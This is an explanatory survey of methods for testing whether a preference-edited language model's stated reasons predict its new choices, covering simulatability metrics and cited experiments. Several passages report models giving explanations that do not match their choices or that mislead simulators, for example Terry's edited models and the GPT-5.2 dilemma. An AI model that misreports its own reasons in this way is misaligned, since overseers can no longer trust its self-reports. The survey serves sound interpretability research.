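# Predicting a preference-edited language model's new choices from its own explanations

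## Edited preferences, stated reasons and held-out choices

Further training can change which options a large language model picks. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer quiet flats to large ones. A user shows the model two flats, it picks the smaller one on a back street, and the user asks why. The model answers that noise matters more to it than floor space. A second person reads only that answer and guesses which flat the model will pick from each of ten new pairs. If the answer improves the guesses, it contains some information about the model's new preferences. There is disagreement about what else better guesses would show, particularly whether the stated reason had anything to do with the choice.

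The developer's training is a preference edit, an intervention meant to change which options a model prefers. It turns a base model into an edited model. A model's self-explanation is the set of reasons it gives for its own choices, and the simulator is the person or second model that guesses those choices. The ten new pairs are held-out choices because neither the edit nor the explanation used them. The flats example is adapted from *Self-Interpretability*, in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between condominiums, among many other things, according to randomly assigned preferences about features such as natural light and quiet surroundings.

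### Reading preferences from choices

Researchers can't observe a model's preferences directly, so they infer them from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced-choice prompts that describe two states of the world, labeled A and B, and tell the model to reply with only one letter. For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. When GPT-4o was offered 3,000 dollars or a car, it replied "A" whichever option came first. At 10,000 dollars it chose the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split.

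The standard way to convert such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a score *u*, called its utility, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

Equal utilities give a probability of one half. Fitting the choice model means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. When options have measurable features, an option's utility is often a weighted sum of them, and each attribute weight is how much a feature counts for or against the option. Suppose a base model gives quiet a weight of 1 and size a weight of 2, and it has to choose between a quiet flat (1 on quiet, 0 on size) and a large flat (0 on quiet, 1 on size). The quiet flat's utility is 1 lower, so the model picks it about 27% of the time. If an edit changes the weights to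 3 and 1, the quiet flat's utility is 2 higher, and the model picks it about 88% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues used a related model, the Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, so some options have less settled values than others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the Thurstonian procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is no better than chance, although work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8%. "Preference" here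 therefore means a stable pattern in what a model picks when asked to choose, which need not motivate anything else the model does.

Options differ in many ways at once, so a list of choices does not reveal which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student was drawn by small classes, not by Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model with both features does not include this common-sense assumption, so it treats either as a plausible cause. A stated reason, if accurate, would identify which difference mattered.

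### How a preference edit works

Most preference edits use fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a fairly small set of new examples. For the flats, each example would describe two flats and give the quieter one as the answer, and training would adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. The examples don't have to state that noise level determines the answer.

*The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to each pick one particular word over random alternatives, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Preferences can also be edited without training. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shifted a model's choices between two tasks by adding a "preference vector" to its internal activity on the words of one task and subtracting it on the words of the other.

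Mazeika and colleagues edited a model's preferences and measured the result. Their approach, which they call utility control, aimed to replace the model's utilities, some of which they found politically biased, with those of a more defensible body. They chose a citizen assembly, a group drawn by lot to represent a population, and simulated it. For each question, they drew six profiles from 2023 US census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each a party at random. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted in character as each person. The target was each option's share of the six votes.

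They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 10,196 such questions. The training pushed the model's probabilities for the two answer letters towards the assembly's vote shares, so the target was a mild preference after a four-to-two vote and a strong one after a unanimous vote. It also penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to keep the rest of its behaviour intact. On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

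The change was large, removing about two thirds of the disagreements. Political bias also fell visibly. But the test questions reused outcomes from training. All 12,746 questions came from pairing 373 outcomes, and the split divided questions, not outcomes, so an average outcome in the test had already appeared in about 55 training questions. A model could do well by learning where each outcome stands in the assembly's ranking, without learning any principle that would extend to new outcomes.

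More recent work suggests that a trained preference is weaker on questions unlike those used in training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, and varied the share of answers that came from each group. On reworded training questions, the models favoured the more common group's answers even more heavily than the training data did. On questions that the training had not covered, their answers moved in the same direction, but less. Predictions of held-out choices should therefore assume a weaker preference on unfamiliar questions, where an explanation that describes the preference at full strength will mislead. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. A model may therefore choose somewhat differently when it writes out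 its reasons first than when it has to reply with only a letter, so a fair test has to hold that condition fixed.

### Three questions about an edited model

The rise in accuracy from 73.2% to 90.6% measures only the model's choices. The prompts allowed only "A" or "B", the training adjusted the probabilities of those two letters, and nobody asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy would have been the same whether the edited model explained itself in the assembly's terms, in the terms it would have used before the edit, or incoherently. There were also no reference reasons to compare an explanation with, because the target was a count of votes by six simulated people, who may each have voted for different reasons.

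We therefore need to ask separately whether the choices changed as intended, whether the model's stated reasons match the choices it now makes, and whether the content of those reasons caused the choices.

The answers can differ in the flats example. Suppose most of the quiet flats in the training examples were on high floors, and the model learned to prefer high floors instead of quiet. If it then explains that it likes high floors, the edit has failed but the explanation is correct. If it explains that it likes quiet, a developer who compares the explanation with the purpose of the edit will wrongly accept it. An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model decides, whatever the developer intended. The tester therefore has to score the simulator's guesses against the edited model's actual choices, not against the target of the edit.

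In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) edited a model's preferences and found that its answers and reasons often didn't match afterwards. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites, using 99 examples, and another to name teams from coastal states. Both copies then gave political answers far from the base model's, though not along the partisan lines he had predicted. The base model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while the edited models occasionally gave 1. Terry put that 1 into the conversation as the model's own reply and asked it to elaborate, 50 times. The Southern model sometimes defended the 1. At other times it said it should have answered 9, or argued that marriage equality is a basic human right, an explanation from which a reader would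 predict the wrong rating.

Mismatches between a model's stated reasons and its choices also occur without preference editing. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

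It is harder to show that a model's stated reasons cause its choices than to show that they match them. The same training might separately make an edited model pick flats by how quiet they are and describe itself as fond of quiet. The description would be accurate, and a simulator could use it to predict the model's choices, but changing the description would not change those choices. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier work on models trained to take risks, where the training may have instilled both the tendency and the self-description. Correct predictions cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model uses its stated reasons to choose.

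### Why predict new choices

The idea of testing an explanation by what it lets someone predict goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one.

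Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations reveal the answer in the forward version. LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour around one input, reports a predicted probability, so a person who sees its explanation of an input hardly needs to think about what the model did with it. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the explained ones, and measured how well the same people did before they saw any explanations. They also changed the counterfactual task so that people had to predict the model's output on an altered input, and later studies adopted this form. Most explanation methods showed no clear benefit under these conditions, but LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of personal data, and one other method helped on altered inputs. People's ratings of an explanation did not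 predict how much it helped them.

Explanations in ordinary language can also reveal the choice they explain. "I chose the first flat because it is quieter" contains the choice, and a predictor could infer it equally well from any fluent reason in favour of the first flat, including one the model made up afterwards. New pairs remove that advantage because the predictor has to apply the reason to flats that did not exist when the model gave it. Some pairs will also test how the model weighs quiet against other features, such as whether it would take a slightly quieter flat at half the size. A reason that reflects the model's real trade-off would help predict that choice, whereas "I like quiet" would not.

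Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this to free-text explanations, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, and called it counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 judged that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but when asked about pork belly, GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find there. Checking only the bacon sandwich answer would not have revealed this inconsistency.

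Good predictions on new items are harder to fake, but they are still possible without an informative explanation. With only ten pairs, random guessing would get eight or more right about once in eighteen attempts. A simulator who knows that most people like quiet could also do well without an explanation. This is why the comparison with unaided guesses matters, and why an edit towards an unusual preference makes a better test than an edit towards an ordinary one.

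No published study appears to have edited a model's preferences, collected its free-text reasons, and then had a simulator predict held-out choices from those reasons. The evidence comes from studies that each test part of this design.

| Study | Preference edit | Reasons collected | Who predicts from the reasons | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Yes | None | Nobody | New pairs of familiar outcomes |
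| Liu and colleagues | Yes | None scored | Nobody | Questions outside the training set |
| Terry | Yes | Free text | Nobody | Political questions after training on sports |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Yes | Attribute weights | Nobody | New pairs, used to estimate the real weights |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Free text | People and models | Related questions |
| Mayne and colleagues | No | Free text | Models | Similar cases from real datasets |

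Combining these parts assumes that explanations from edited models are about as informative as explanations from unedited ones, which none of the six studies tests. Terry's results give some reason to doubt it. His base model almost always justified its ratings straightforwardly, while the edited versions contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, even when defending ratings that the base model shared. He suspects that fine-tuning may have made them less coherent in general. If so, a simulator could fail to predict an edited model's choices because the edit had damaged the model's ability to explain anything, and we would learn little about its new preferences from that failure.

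## How the test is run and scored

The complete test has six steps. In order, a tester would:

1. Fine-tune the base model on example choices and keep an unedited copy.
2. Have both models choose between a few pairs of options and explain their choices.
3. Select the held-out pairs.
4. Record each model's choice on every held-out pair, in a fresh conversation each time.
5. Ask a simulator to predict the edited model's choices, first without its explanation and then with it.
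6. Compare both sets of predictions with the choices that the edited model made.

The fresh conversations matter because a language model can read whatever came earlier in the same conversation. A model that has just picked six quiet flats can infer from the transcript that it prefers quiet, and one that has just stated that preference may pick quiet flats to be consistent. Plunkett and colleagues prevented both. Their edited models made 50 new choices on behalf of each of 100 invented characters, with every choice in its own conversation, and reported their attribute weights in other conversations. To get the weights, the researchers told the model to make a decision without revealing it, so the model could not infer the weights from a written choice.

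The researchers also set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model almost always gives its most probable answer. This makes choices easy to reproduce but hides how strong each preference is, since a 51% preference for a quiet flat produces the same answer as a 99% preference. Repeating each choice at an ordinary temperature reveals the difference.

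Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, wrote the prediction step as two formulas. Let *x* be the explained item, *y* the model's answer to it, *e* the explanation, *x′* a new item and *P* the simulator. The two predictions are

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The simulator sees the model's answer both times, so an improvement should come from the stated reasons rather than from learning which flat the model picked. A simulator that is a language model can make the two predictions in separate conversations, but people remember their first guess and may do better on the second because they have thought about the item for longer.

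### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues' 2023 test included no guesses made without the model's explanations. Later researchers have replaced its main score but kept much of its procedure.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. In the human-preference task, the model reads a post and two replies and picks the more helpful reply. This task is closer to a preference test because the model chooses between two options and justifies its choice by their features, such as how specific the advice is.

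Language models wrote new items for each explanation: ten for StrategyQA and six for the human-preference task. A simulator then read the explanation and predicted how the model that gave it would answer each item. People disagreed about how much to read into an explanation. In one case, the model had explained that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought a reader could use this to predict the model's answer on whether turtles outlive sharks, because the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others objected that it mentions neither turtles nor sharks.

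Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by having the simulator judge whether the explanation, together with common knowledge, entails an answer. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, even though the conclusion is false. "Omnivores can eat meat" does not entail anything about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so the simulator should respond that it cannot tell.

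The first score, precision, is the share of the simulator's predictions that were correct. Write *C\** for the set of new items on which the simulator gave an answer, *h(x′)* for its prediction and *o(x′)* for the model's real answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

The second, generality, measures how varied those items are. If *α* measures the similarity of two items, for instance by the words they share, generality is one minus the average similarity:

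$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

An explanation needs to be precise and to apply to many choices. "I take the quieter flat if the two are otherwise identical" may be perfectly precise, but it rarely applies because hardly any real pair of flats is otherwise identical. The scores for these two qualities were almost uncorrelated in the experiment, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

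Precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9% on StrategyQA, with people as simulators, and from 85.2% to 93.0% on the human-preference task, with GPT-4 as the simulator. Precision did not clearly depend on whether a model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues also reported, on a 2024 conference poster, that people's explanations were far more precise than the models'.

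The 93% precision is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt asked for new items whose answers one could guess confidently, and because precision excludes the items on which the simulator could not predict an answer, about a fifth of the human-preference items. Most importantly, there is no figure for how well GPT-4 would have predicted the choices without the explanations. It might have done nearly as well by assuming that the model would favour the more detailed reply.

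Two further checks gave better results. In the first, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect an explanation that argues for the wrong answer. It may miss a subtler fault, such as citing quiet when the choice depended on high floors.

In the second, people rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012, or 0.021 by rank). The raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so careless rating can't explain the result. A developer who finds an edited model's explanations sensible has learned almost nothing about whether they predict its choices.

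In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) later extended both scores to news summaries and medical advice, where nobody could predict the exact wording. They split each explanation into points and counted how many appeared in the new output. Precision was above 0.8 for summaries and between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical advice, and they concluded that the test suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. Choosing between flats with listed features is closer to a skill task.

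They also included a control that would be useful for edited models. When they gave the model its original explanation before it produced the new output, precision rose to 1.00. If an edited model, shown its own explanation, picks exactly the flats that the simulator predicted, the simulator must have understood the explanation. Any wrong predictions in the ordinary test would then arise because the model doesn't normally choose the way it described.

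### People and models as simulators

People are slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model as the simulator. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could stand in for people using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.504 between one person and another. On the human-preference task, the figures were 0.296 and 0.265. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, but on the human-preference task people agreed little with each other. The precision figures for that task therefore reflect what GPT-4 could predict, and a person might have predicted something else.

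Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found weaker agreement. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, and a model simulator matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a simulator's confidence that it understands the model can't replace scoring its predictions.

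The model simulators in the same study gained far more than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one. The scoring may account for part of this difference, because people had to guess every time but the models could decline. On one type of question, the weaker model's unaided accuracy was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that a refusal counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise the score merely by leading the simulator to guess instead of declining, since a blind guess is right half the time. Requiring a guess on every held-out pair or giving half a point for "cannot tell" avoids this problem.

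Simulators also have their own biases. Hong and Roth found that theirs tended to repeat the model's original answer, and that explanations usually weakened this tendency. The five simulators used by Mayne and colleagues also made the opposite error. When the model's answer to a related case stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and less often with one. Part of an explanation's benefit may therefore come from correcting the simulator's biases, and a less biased simulator wouldn't need that correction.

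The choice of simulator can decide whether explanations help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports results for five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, which predicted models' behaviour from a transcript with or without an explanation. Ordinary explanations gave no improvement. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves had mixed effects because these explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped the weak simulators and misled the strong ones, so a test with a single simulator could have supported either conclusion.

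### Gain and the noise ceiling

Later metrics added the comparison with unaided predictions that precision lacks. Simulatability gain is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, and one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. To make such cases comparable, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible and called the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

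$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

An NSG of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, and 0 means that it made no difference to accuracy. Negative values mean that it misled the simulator. The lowest possible score depends on unaided accuracy, and a fall from 90% to 70% gives an NSG of −2. The score is unstable when unaided accuracy is high. If a simulator gets 192 of 200 pairs right unaided, two more correct predictions produce an NSG of 0.25. This is a particular problem for small preference edits, which leave most choices unchanged and so make unaided prediction easy.

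NSG also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is false if the model doesn't always repeat its own choice. In the example with attribute weights of 3 for quiet and 1 for size, the edited model picked the quiet flat about 88% of the time. The best possible predictor always names the quiet flat and is wrong in the remaining 12% of cases. If the model picks the first option in pair *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the noise ceiling over *n* pairs is

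$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)$$

and the share of the attainable gain that an explanation delivers is

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{K - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the NSG a perfect predictor would reach. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Both models' explanations gave an NSG of about 35%, which was about 46% of the maximum for Qwen and about 38% for Gemma.

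An edit can make a model more or less decisive, so the ceiling on prediction accuracy has to be estimated from the edited model's own repeated choices. With only a few repeats, the estimate will be too high. When a model is undecided about a pair, the correct ceiling is 50%, but its more frequent answer makes up about 62% of ten tries on average. One remedy is to identify the usual choice from half of the tries and measure how often the model makes it again in the other half.

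### Choosing held-out pairs

The scores depend heavily on which pairs the tester picks. If a held-out pair is almost identical to the explained one, the simulator can repeat the original answer without using the reasons in the explanation. In the study with 28 people, Hong and Roth found that many follow-up questions were near-paraphrases of the original. People did well on these without help, and often said that the explanation only confirmed their guess.

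A held-out item can also be so distant that the explanation no longer determines the answer. Chen and colleagues included an example in the prompt they used to generate new items. The model has explained that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale against a pea, because the bird weighs about two grams and the pea about one. The new question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues object that this tests whether the simulator and the model share a piece of general knowledge. The model might compare weights exactly as it described and still give an unexpected answer because it is wrong about the bill's weight.

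Describing a flat only as "on Mill Road" would leave the simulator to guess whether the model thinks Mill Road is noisy, so the description should state the noise level. Mayne and colleagues took related cases from real datasets with listed features and allowed at most two features to differ from the explained case, which is enough to show how features trade off against each other. They also tried limits of one, three and five features, and NSG fell as the distance grew. A score therefore means little unless the report also states how far the held-out items were from the explained ones.

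For a preference edit, the pairs also have to be ones on which the edit could matter. If one flat is both quieter and larger, a model that values both will pick it before and after the edit, whatever the weights. Suppose instead that one flat leads by *q* on quiet and the other by *s* on size. The base model, with weights of 1 and 2, picks the quieter flat when *q* is more than twice *s*. The edited model, with weights of 3 and 1, does so when *q* is more than a third of *s*. Their usual choices differ only between those limits:

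$$\frac{s}{3} < q < 2s$$

Pairs in this range also distinguish a rough explanation from an exact one. Given "Quiet matters more to me than size", the simulator will expect the edited model to choose the quieter flat when *q* exceeds *s* and the larger flat when it doesn't. This is correct in the upper part of the range, but the edited model still takes the quieter flat when *q* is between a third of *s* and *s*. "Quiet matters three times as much to me as size" leads to correct predictions in both parts. A tester who used only pairs with a large difference in quiet would find the two explanations equally good.

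Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, went further and kept only the generated questions on which the model and the simulator gave different answers. The simulator then can't succeed by assuming that the model's answer matches its own. This selection leaves more room for an explanation to help, but the overall accuracy no longer describes typical pairs.

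### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a tester has 200 held-out pairs of flats, and the edit flipped the model's choice on 40 of them. When the simulator is given no explanation, or only the base model's explanation, it predicts that the model will choose as it did before the edit. The edited model's explanation changes some of these predictions.

| Correct predictions | Unchanged pairs (160) | Flipped pairs (40) | All pairs (200) |
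|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, or the old one | 160 | 0 | 160 (80%) |
| New explanation | 150 | 30 | 180 (90%) |

The explanation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Unaided accuracy was 20 points below 100%, so NSG is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If the edited model's choices are slightly random and the best possible predictor would get 190 pairs right, the largest possible gain was 15 points, and the actual gain was two thirds of that.

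The simulator in the first row scored 80% even though it missed every choice that the edit had changed. This failure would be even harder to notice with a smaller edit. If the edit had flipped only 10 pairs, a simulator that had no information about the edit would have scored 95%.

Different patterns of correct predictions can also produce the same 90%. A more cautious explanation might lead the simulator to predict all 160 unchanged pairs correctly and 20 of the 40 flipped ones. Gain and NSG would be the same, but this explanation reveals half of the changes with no false alarms, whereas the one in the table reveals three quarters of them with ten false alarms. A developer looking for unwanted changes would probably prefer the explanation in the table.

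Hase and Potts had a similar problem when they tested whether a simulator could tell that a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. The hints changed only a minority of answers, and accuracy depends strongly on the size of that minority. They therefore replaced accuracy with the G-mean, which is the square root of recall times specificity. Here, recall is the share of flipped pairs that the simulator predicts correctly, and specificity is the same share for unchanged pairs. The new explanation has a G-mean of √(0.75 × 0.94), or about 0.84. The cautious one scores 0.71, and the predictions made without an explanation score 0. It is safest to report recall and specificity separately as well, because the G-mean alone doesn't show how they differ.

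Some flips may be due to chance rather than the edit, because a model can choose differently when given the same pair twice. Recording the base model's choices twice gives an estimate of how many. If its choices differ on eight of the 200 pairs, about eight flips would be expected without any edit. Comparing each model's most frequent choice over several tries removes most of these chance flips.

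The tester also needs to know how far chance could have produced the gain. The same simulator predicted the same pairs twice, so only the pairs on which it went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, affect the difference. Hase and Potts call the explanation "actively helpful" in the former case and "actively harmful" in the latter. In the example, it helped on *b* = 30 pairs and harmed on *c* = 10. With *n* = 200 pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain is

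$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.10 \pm 0.06$$

The true gain is plausibly between 4 and 16 points. The interval is about 0.2 to 0.7 for NSG and about 60% to 86% for accuracy on the flipped pairs. Two hundred pairs are enough to show that this explanation helps, but too few to show whether the gain is small or large.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the pairs aren't independent. If the tester made 200 pairs from 20 flats, one flat that the simulator misjudges will make many predictions wrong at once. If all the predictions rest on a single explanation, the interval also leaves out how much the quality of the model's explanations varies from one occasion to another. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the score varies. Hase and Potts repeated each experiment five times and redrew both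 the test questions and the repetitions. A test of an edited model should also redraw the flats and the explanations.

### Crossing old and new explanations with old and new choices

So far the tester has compared predictions with the edited model's choices only. The base model's choices are available too, and so are its explanations, which makes four combinations. The invented example gives these results:

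| | Base model's choices | Edited model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's explanation | 200 (100%) | 160 (80%) |
| Edited model's explanation | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |

The simulator makes one set of predictions from each explanation, and the tester scores that set against both models' choices. On a flipped pair, a prediction that is wrong for one model is right for the other. The predictions from the edited model's explanation therefore match the base model's choices on 150 unchanged pairs and on the 10 flipped pairs where the simulator did not predict the change.

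The top left cell shows whether the base model could explain itself. If it scores well there but the edited model scores badly in the bottom right, the edit may have damaged the model's ability to explain itself, as Terry suspected of his sports-team models, or created preferences that the model can't describe. If both scores are low, the edit is probably not the cause.

The top right cell shows how much of the new behaviour the old reasons still predict, and the edited model's explanation has to score higher than this. A high score in the bottom left is a bad sign, because an explanation that predicts the old choices just as well as the new ones doesn't capture what the edit changed. If the edited model kept giving its old reasons, the two rows would be identical, with 100% on the left and 80% on the right.

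The difference between the columns depends only on the flipped pairs, because the models agree on all the others. The old explanation fits the base model 20 points better than it fits the edited model, and the new one fits the edited model 10 points better than it fits the base model. We should expect this reversal if the explanation changed along with the preferences.

The selection of choices for the models to explain also affects whether the comparison is fair. If the base model explains why it took the large flat and the edited model explains why it took the quiet one, the simulator can infer a good deal from the choices alone. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, they used only cases where both models had given the same answer. After a preference edit, however, the two models agree mainly where the edit made little difference, and their reasons may be least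 revealing there. Asking each model to describe its preferences in general avoids this problem but tests a different kind of explanation.

Nobody has published all four combinations for a preference edit. Plunkett and colleagues measured one of them by asking the unedited models for their attribute weights and correlating the answers with the weights behind the edited models' choices. The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. The edit had assigned the new weights at random, so the old reports were useless for predicting them, which makes this an unusually clean test. After a milder edit, the old explanation would still predict most choices.

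Hong and Roth's study of reading-comprehension questions comes closest to a full grid, but it compares different models instead of one model before and after an edit. They gave a simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. Reasoning about a passage contains information about the passage, which helps predict any competent reader's answers. An explanation of a preference for quiet flats contains less such information, but it may still prompt the simulator to draw on what most people want from a flat.

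## The case that explanations reveal how a model decides

Suppose a simulator has seen an edited model pick a quiet flat, and it predicts the model's next choices better when it also reads the model's reasons. The reasons must then contain information about whatever carries over from one choice to the next, which is roughly what people mean by how someone decides. On this view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves these predictions.

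The view can hold even if the model decides badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a study of training models to act consistently with their explanations, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but a safety team that knew it could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer. An explanation that revealed an unintended preference would likewise be useful to a developer.

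On this view, an explanation can describe how a model decides even if it didn't help produce the choice. In a summary of their study on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say they ask whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not the model needed the explanation to reach its answer. They expect more capable models to reason more internally, so written reasons will affect the answer less often, but people will still want to know whether those reasons are accurate. They also think prediction will stay useful longer than an older test, in which researchers planted a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether a model that followed the cue acknowledged it. Recent models rarely follow such cues, so the older test has few cases to check.

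### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

The best evidence that explanations reveal how a model decides comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on two-option questions from seven public datasets. Three datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). Three others concerned whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned over $50,000, and whether a bank's customer would open a deposit account. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas. A typical question listed a patient's age, sex, symptoms and test results and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The model gave an answer, an explanation and a list of the most important factors.

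The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset. Five simulator models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation.

Explanations from all 18 models made their answers easier to predict. Averaged over the five simulators, accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and NSG, the share of the possible improvement achieved, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, so its explanations removed about a third of the errors. NSG rose with every increase in size among the Qwen models, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models, and neither did the amount of reasoning before answering. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest NSG. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so an explanation that cites a patient's details is of little use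 for predicting its answers.

The models also rated their own confidence, and their explanations were more useful when they reported higher confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised prediction accuracy by 16.8 points when its reported confidence was high, 8.9 when it was medium and 2.9 when it was low. Across all the models, high-confidence answers were correct no more often than the others, so the ratings may reflect how settled a model's own rule is. That would fit the view that explanations reveal how a model decides. But a model that is sure about one patient probably gives the same answer for similar patients, and a firmly worded explanation could improve predictions just by leading the simulator to expect no change.

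How much the explanations helped also depended on which simulator used them. Qwen3-32B, the weakest without explanations, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with them. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini 3 Flash did better without explanations than Qwen3-32B did with them, although it predicted a smaller sample of cases. A better simulator may be able to infer much of what an explanation contains. Gemini 3 Flash still made 23% fewer errors with the explanations, but Mayne and colleagues note that none of their simulators was state of the art.

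### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in some cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B. These figures overstate the harm done by the explanations, because the definition does not require the simulators to have been right beforehand, and the figures therefore include some cases that all five would have got wrong anyway.

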